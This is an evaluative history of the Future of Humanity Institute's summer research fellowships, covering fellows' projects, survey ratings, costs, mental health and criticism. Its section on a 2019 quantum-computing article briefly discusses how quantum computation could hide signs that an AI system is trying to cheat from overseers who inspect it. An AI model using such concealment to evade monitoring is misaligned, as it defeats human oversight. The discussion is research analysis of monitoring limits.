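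The model also assumes that the movement cannot change δ. This is awkward for a project at the Future of Humanity Institute, where many people hoped to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and Sempere and Trammell named it as a subject for future work. They also assumed that all members have the same abilities, although earning to give might make sense for a few people with very high salaries long after it stopped making sense for everyone else.

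Despite these limits, the project changed its authors' minds about earning to give. Many effective altruists thought it had become less valuable because the movement's money had grown faster than its membership. Trammell had disagreed in a podcast interview in March 2020 because he expected the balance between money and people to fluctuate, so donors could invest and wait until money was scarce again. In the model, however, a patient movement that can hire outsiders eventually has all its own members do direct work or recruit instead of earning to give. The authors concluded that Trammell's argument had been wrong, but they were unsure whether effective altruism had already reached the point where earning to give should begin to disappear.

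### Quantum computers and AI alignment

The best-documented project from 2019 is *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, an article by Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Moreno, a doctoral student in quantum computing in Madrid. Sevilla and Moreno (2019) asked whether people trying to make AI systems pursue the right goals needed to understand quantum computers, and concluded that most did not. The article describes Sevilla as an FHI summer research fellow, although the 2019 programme belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism.

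They reduced quantum computing to three rules of thumb. A quantum computer can be faster than an ordinary one, usually modestly and occasionally exponentially. Nobody can efficiently read its state while it is running. It cannot interact with the outside world without losing at least part of its quantum state.

Their argument depends mainly on the first rule. Quantum computers had so far helped people solve well-defined problems faster, but as far as the authors knew, they had never helped anyone work out how to define a problem. They thought alignment research was still stuck on defining its problems. A designer who wants an AI system to have safe goals can therefore treat a quantum computer as a very fast ordinary one. If a design would stop being safe once the system got much more computing power, it was not really safe before.

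Monitoring a system while it runs is harder. Some proposed safeguards rely on looking inside an AI system for signs that it is trying to cheat, and a quantum computer would hide much of what was happening. Unexplained encryption in an ordinary program looks suspicious, but a quantum program might have an innocent reason to hide information, because it needs to do so to run quickly. But an overseer with a quantum computer could check the work of an AI system that had only an ordinary one.

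Sevilla and Moreno called their article exploratory and warned that they might have missed something important. They gave less weight to the monitoring problem because most alignment research in 2019 was about designing the right incentives. That reason is weaker now that many researchers study the inside of AI models and monitor their behaviour. The practical conclusion has held up better, because today's leading AI systems run on conventional chips.

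People around Sevilla helped improve the article. Anders Sandberg, who later wrote a history of FHI, suggested the rule about interaction with the outside world, and another reader kept out a false claim about the limits of quantum computers.

### What the fellows did next

In *My experience on a summer research programme*, Sevilla wrote that he would have carried on his side projects with effective altruists in Spain even without the fellowship. He gave it more credit for his career. During the summer he wrote a new career plan and applied for seven jobs and grants. The Effective Altruism Foundation funded him to continue a project he had begun that summer, a model of the best time to act on a problem. He also left with a list of about 80 research ideas, and felt that he had gone from loving the idea of being a researcher to loving research.

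Monrad's later work also has a fairly direct connection with the fellowship. In March 2022 he was a consultant for NTI and still worked with several of the competition's organisers and judges. The prize had introduced him to people there, though he did not say it led to the job.

The connection is much weaker for some other fellows. Sempere was already known as a forecaster when he arrived, and had been publishing a monthly forecasting newsletter since at least April 2020, three months before the programme began. Voo already worked in technology policy, and Ng was already researching AI governance.

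By the time Hadshar and Lorch wrote their review, Dorner had started studying science, technology and policy at ETH Zurich, Sharma had started a master's degree in public health and Ng one in China studies, and Sivadas had finished his doctorate in electrical engineering and become a postdoctoral researcher at NASA. Sharma's degree fits well with his summer project on disease surveillance, but he may well have decided to study public health before the fellowship began, since universities usually choose their master's students months in advance.

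## Judging whether the fellowship was worth its cost

In their review of the 2020 programme for the Future of Humanity Institute, Hadshar and Lorch wrote that they wanted to change what young people went on to do by influencing fellows' career plans, introducing them to useful people and improving their knowledge and skills. They did not expect most of the fellowship's value to come from finished research. By that standard the papers are a poor measure of success, although the institute's programme page still gave a research article or similar as the expected output.

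Careers take years to develop, and the organisers expected most of the benefits to become visible only later, so their survey at the end of the summer could measure only early signs.

### What fellows and mentors reported

The organisers asked fellows how much better or worse the fellowship was than what they would have done otherwise. The average answer was 8.58 out of 10. The lowest was 5, which the organisers treated as no better than the alternative. They also asked how strongly fellows would recommend the programme to a friend with a similar background, and the average was 8.89. The fellow who gave the 5 answered 2 to this question, and nobody else went below 7. The organisers think that fellow had a frustrating summer.

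These answers show that nearly everyone preferred the fellowship to the alternative, but not by how much. An 8 could mean a somewhat more interesting summer or a different career. Hadshar and Lorch also noted that Covid-19 had left many fellows with worse alternatives. Someone whose other plans had fallen through might give a 9 to a programme they would have given a 7 in a normal year.

The organisers also asked fellows how many people they knew who had spent more time than they had on questions about the long-term future and whom they would feel comfortable asking for advice. The median fellow had known five such people before the summer and gained six more. This count is harder to inflate than a satisfaction score, but it does not show whether fellows ever contacted those people again.

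The review describes the fellows' career changes anonymously. One fellow found a paid research position with their mentor, one received two grants to continue their project and do related work, and one became an affiliate of a research organisation that prioritises the long-term future. Four fellows became more likely to work on subjects that matter for the long-term future, four moved towards further study, and four got a clearer idea of what to work on during a master's degree or doctorate. Eleven had mentors who intended to talk to them again about their careers. These groups may overlap, so their sum may not equal the number of fellows who changed course.

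A job or a grant is much stronger evidence than a fellow saying they are now more likely to do something. The organisers listed a new position or new funding as a career benefit for at most three of the 27. Two others decided that research careers were probably not for them, which also counts as a success if the aim is to help people choose well. Similarly, the 2019 fellowship helped at least one fellow decide to turn down a job at an effective altruism organisation, which Daniel considered one of the programme's most valuable results.

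Mentors were less enthusiastic than fellows, but still positive. They rated mentoring 7.2 out of 10 compared with what they would otherwise have done, and none gave a rating below 6. These ratings counted the benefits to their fellows as well as to themselves. Four mentors learned something useful about a subject. Mentors also changed their minds about how promising nine of the fellows were, although the organisers do not say in which direction. One mentor saved a good deal of time because their fellow took on a project the mentor would otherwise have done, and an hour of the fellow's work was worth almost as much as an hour of the mentor's.

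### Whether 2019 went better

Daniel had asked the 2019 fellows the same two questions and gave the results in his comment on *My experience on a summer research programme*. Ten of the eleven answered 9 or 10 when they compared the fellowship with their alternative, and one answered 8. He did not give the average, but it must lie between these two figures:

- if all ten answered 9: (10 × 9 + 8) / 11 = 8.9
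- if all ten answered 10: (10 × 10 + 8) / 11 = 9.8

Either way, 2019 scored higher than 2020, which averaged 8.58. One unhappy person does not explain the difference, since leaving out the fellow who answered 5 would raise the 2020 average only to about 8.7. The pandemic should have raised the 2020 score by making the alternatives worse.

The other ratings do not show a clear decline. When asked about recommending the programme to a friend, nine of the 2019 fellows answered 9 or 10 and the other two answered 7 and 8, so the average was between 8.7 and 9.5. The 2020 average of 8.89 falls within that range. Mentoring scored slightly higher in 2020 than in 2019.

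Hadshar and Lorch nevertheless thought that 2019 had produced proportionally more clear successes by the same stage. They suggested that the smaller group might have received more attention per person, or that successes had been easier to spot among 11 people than among 27. Working remotely might have made the programme less valuable. The difference could also have been luck, since one or two exceptional people make a large difference to such a small group.

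Cook (2025) wrote in *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* that the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had deliberately taken only four fellows that summer to keep the quality of mentoring and its hiring standards high. But FHI's larger programme could still have been the right choice even if fellows benefited less on average. It had nearly two and a half times as many fellows in 2020 as in 2019, so if each gained two-thirds as much, the total benefit would still have been over 60% greater.

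### What it cost

Hadshar and Lorch estimated how much time the programme had taken from everyone except the fellows. Neither had tracked their hours, so all these figures are guesses.

| Work | Estimated hours |
|---|---|
| Organising, by Hadshar and Lorch | 280 |
| Mentoring | 170 |
| Administration | 110–130 |
| Introductory conversations with FHI researchers | 100 |
| Reviewing applications | 40–60 |
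| Advising the organisers on their plans | 4–20 |
| Total | 704–760 |

The total is 26 to 28 hours per fellow, which across all fellows is a little over four months of full-time work for one person. The mentoring figure is plausible. If 24 fellows each met a mentor for 45 minutes a week, they would have spent 108 hours in meetings over six weeks. The organisers assumed that meetings took up two-thirds of a mentor's time, which would bring total mentoring time to 162 hours.

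Organising the 2019 fellowship took about 200 hours, or 18 for each of the eleven fellows. In 2020 it took about 10 hours per fellow, even though the organisers had to redesign the programme and deal with more than three times as many applications. The drop was partly an economy of scale, since a talk takes no longer to arrange for 27 people than for eleven. But it also fits the suggestion that fellows in 2019 received more attention. In 2020 Hadshar and Lorch worked seven weeks between them, spending three on selection and one and a half on planning. That left about 100 hours for running the programme, or less than four hours per fellow.

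The table leaves out two large inputs, the stipends and the fellows' own time. Stipends were the only thing FHI spent money on for the programme, but the organisers did not publish the amount, so outsiders cannot calculate the cost in pounds of each career change. If all 27 fellows worked full-time for six weeks, they spent about 6,500 hours on the fellowship, eight or nine times as many as the staff and mentors did. Whether the programme was worthwhile therefore depends much more on what the fellows would otherwise have done than on how efficiently Hadshar and Lorch ran it.

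Both organisers thought running the fellowship was a better use of their time than the alternatives. Hadshar would otherwise have worked on improving the Research Scholars Programme, and Lorch would have worked on modelling. They said they had learned a lot, although both found organising stressful at times.

### Mental health

Fifteen of the 27 fellows reported some difficulty with their mental health during the programme, and the organisers judged three of these cases significant. Four of the fifteen said the fellowship had contributed to their difficulties. Two of the four blamed open-ended commitments and unclear paths to success, one mentioned imposter syndrome, and one had trouble with the logistics of time zones.

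Elsewhere in the review, Hadshar and Lorch write that the fellowship worsened the significant difficulties of three fellows, one through pressure and feelings of imposter syndrome and two through unclear expectations. The numbers are consistent if the fellow who struggled with time zones had milder difficulties, but then the programme made things worse for every fellow with significant difficulties.

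Thirteen fellows said that the fellowship had supported them, mostly through one-to-ones and other conversations. They included three of the four who said it had contributed to their difficulties.

The rate of 15 out of 27 is less worrying than it sounds, because the question covered any difficulty at all and the respondents were working remotely in the first summer of a pandemic. The organisers did not find the rate surprising, and nobody knows how the same people would have felt without the fellowship. The four complaints are more informative because the fellows themselves named a cause. Remote work may have aggravated unclear goals and imposter syndrome, but people can have both in an office, and Daniel had been lonely in 2018 even in a building full of researchers.

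The organisers thought some fellows were unsure what they were aiming for because the programme was open-ended and they could succeed in many ways. FHI's talk of an expected research article may have added to the confusion. Hadshar and Lorch wanted future organisers to take the problem more seriously, but warned that one very definite goal would be hard on a different set of fellows. An organiser could instead agree with each fellow, in the first week, what a good summer would look like for them.

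### Whether fellows should have gone elsewhere

The sharpest public criticism of the fellowship came in 2019 from two readers of Sevilla's essay, Siebe Rozendal and Denise Melchin. Besides doubting the quality of supervision, Rozendal thought students at established institutions outside effective altruism would make professional contacts that the movement lacked. This mattered most for people who wanted academic careers, because effective altruism's research institutes could not support doctoral students. He also thought that unless students were unusually self-directed, they would benefit from going elsewhere. He acknowledged that they would have less freedom there and fewer colleagues who shared their aims.

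Melchin called the programme's setup "a bit concerning". Supervision was thin, the work was unpaid, and the best fellows did not receive job offers by default. She worried that students would expect the summer to advance their careers and would give up better opportunities for it. She added that her information was a year or two old.

Some of it was indeed out of date. The 2019 fellows had mentors, and nearly all were paid, although Daniel worried that people without savings would still find the programme hard to afford. He had left out job offers on purpose. He could now write credible references for the fellows he had mentored, and expected to do so for one or two of them within weeks, but he doubted that such benefits would justify the programme by themselves.

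Daniel mostly agreed with his critics on the larger point. He thought many people in effective altruism overestimated the value of working at its organisations. If a friend had considered only this programme for the summer, he would have strongly advised them to look outside the movement as well. He still thought it was a good choice for some people, especially those who wanted to know whether they would like working somewhere like FHI, which they could not learn from an internship at a university laboratory. Melchin replied that Daniel seemed to have put a lot of thought into improving the programme and to have succeeded.

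The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) ran its first fellowship in the same summer as FHI's. CLR reported in *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* that nine people had taken part and that at least four hires and two grants had followed directly. FHI's 27 fellows had fewer such results to show. But CLR's fellowship was also a way to recruit for its expanding research team, so the comparison is weak evidence of which programme taught people more.

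Rozendal's concern about outside contacts is harder to answer with the 2020 survey, which covered only contacts who had thought about the long-term future. Someone who spent the summer in a good virology laboratory might have made just as many useful contacts, none of whom would have counted. Fellows could consider this when they compared the fellowship with their alternative, but they had to imagine how the alternative would have gone.

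### Whether six weeks was enough

Fellows complained that the programme was too short in both 2018, when it lasted six weeks, and 2019, when it lasted eight. The 2019 organisers did not think another two weeks would have added much. In 2020, when the programme was back to six weeks, five fellows wished it had been longer, and the organisers guessed that three more might have benefited from extra time. Two mentors also suggested a longer programme.

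The organisers asked fellows what percentage of the fellowship's value came from each week. The averages were 15%, 17%, 16%, 15%, 14% and 16%, which Hadshar and Lorch took as a sign that the benefits were not tailing off. If so, a seventh week might have been about as valuable as the sixth. But the question is very hard to answer, and fellows who could not tell one week from another may have divided the total evenly. The averages also add up to only 93%, too far below 100% for rounding to explain, so some fellows either left part of the value unassigned or made arithmetic mistakes.

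Hadshar and Lorch thought six weeks was a little too short for a research project, particularly because fellows needed time to settle in. They thought it was long enough for much of what they cared about more, such as meeting people and reconsidering a career. They were not sure that a longer programme was right, but they wanted future organisers to consider it seriously.

The cost estimates give some support to lengthening the fellowship. Selecting fellows, reviewing applications and planning the programme took roughly 220 to 240 hours, nearly a third of the total, and most of that time would have been the same for a ten-week programme. But stipends and fellows' time would have grown with every extra week, and some students could not have stayed longer.

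Current programmes are mostly longer than FHI's, which lasted six weeks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) *CLR Summer Research Fellowship 2026* offered eight weeks at £4,925 a month, while GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* offered twelve weeks in London for £12,000. Under GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, fellows will explore the field for two weeks before settling on a proposal, which would have taken a third of FHI's programme. CLR says that most of the researchers it hired over the last four years had been summer fellows, and GovAI reported that people from its programmes went on in 2025 to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. These results are impressive, but they do not show that the extra weeks caused them, because both organisations choose people who are likely to do well anyway. CLR acknowledged in *Annual Review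 & Fundraiser 2022* that it had not systematically assessed how much difference it had made to the careers of former fellows who joined other organisations.

### How far to trust the evidence

Hadshar and Lorch concluded that the fellowship was "pretty clearly net positive" but not clearly an outstanding success. They had put seven weeks of work into the programme, so the modesty of their verdict makes it easier to believe. They also published the bad ratings along with the good ones and listed their own mistakes. But they were judging their own work, relied mostly on what fellows and mentors had told them, and had made no deliberate effort to draw out criticism.

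High ratings are also normal for programmes of this kind. CLR asked its fellows almost the same question about recommending the programme to a friend. According to *CLR's Annual Report 2021*, the average among those who replied that year was 9.9 out of 10. The following year it was 9.5. FHI's 8.89 looks less remarkable beside these scores, although CLR's groups were smaller and some of its unhappy fellows may not have replied. Daniel doubted that such ratings could establish a programme's value, which he thought would depend on things like what the fellows did in their careers.

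A comparison group would have helped more than better survey questions. More than twenty people reached the interview stage in 2020 without becoming fellows. If the organisers had asked them a year later what they were doing, they could have seen whether the fellows were more likely to be working on the long-term future. The two groups would not have been identical, since FHI presumably chose the applicants it thought strongest, but a small difference in outcomes would have suggested that talented people were taking up this work without the programme's help.

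Hadshar and Lorch planned to survey the fellows again after six months, and possibly after two years. The first survey would have been due in early 2021. No results from either seem to have been published, and it is unclear whether the organisers carried them out.

Public records show a little of what the fellows did next. Two of the sixteen named fellows, Megan Kinniment and Gustavs Zilgalvis, became summer fellows at CLR in 2021, and Kinniment then received a grant from CLR's fund to study on her own. Both were evidently still interested in this kind of research a year later and wanted more preparation than six weeks at FHI had given them, though FHI's programme may not have been the reason for their interest.
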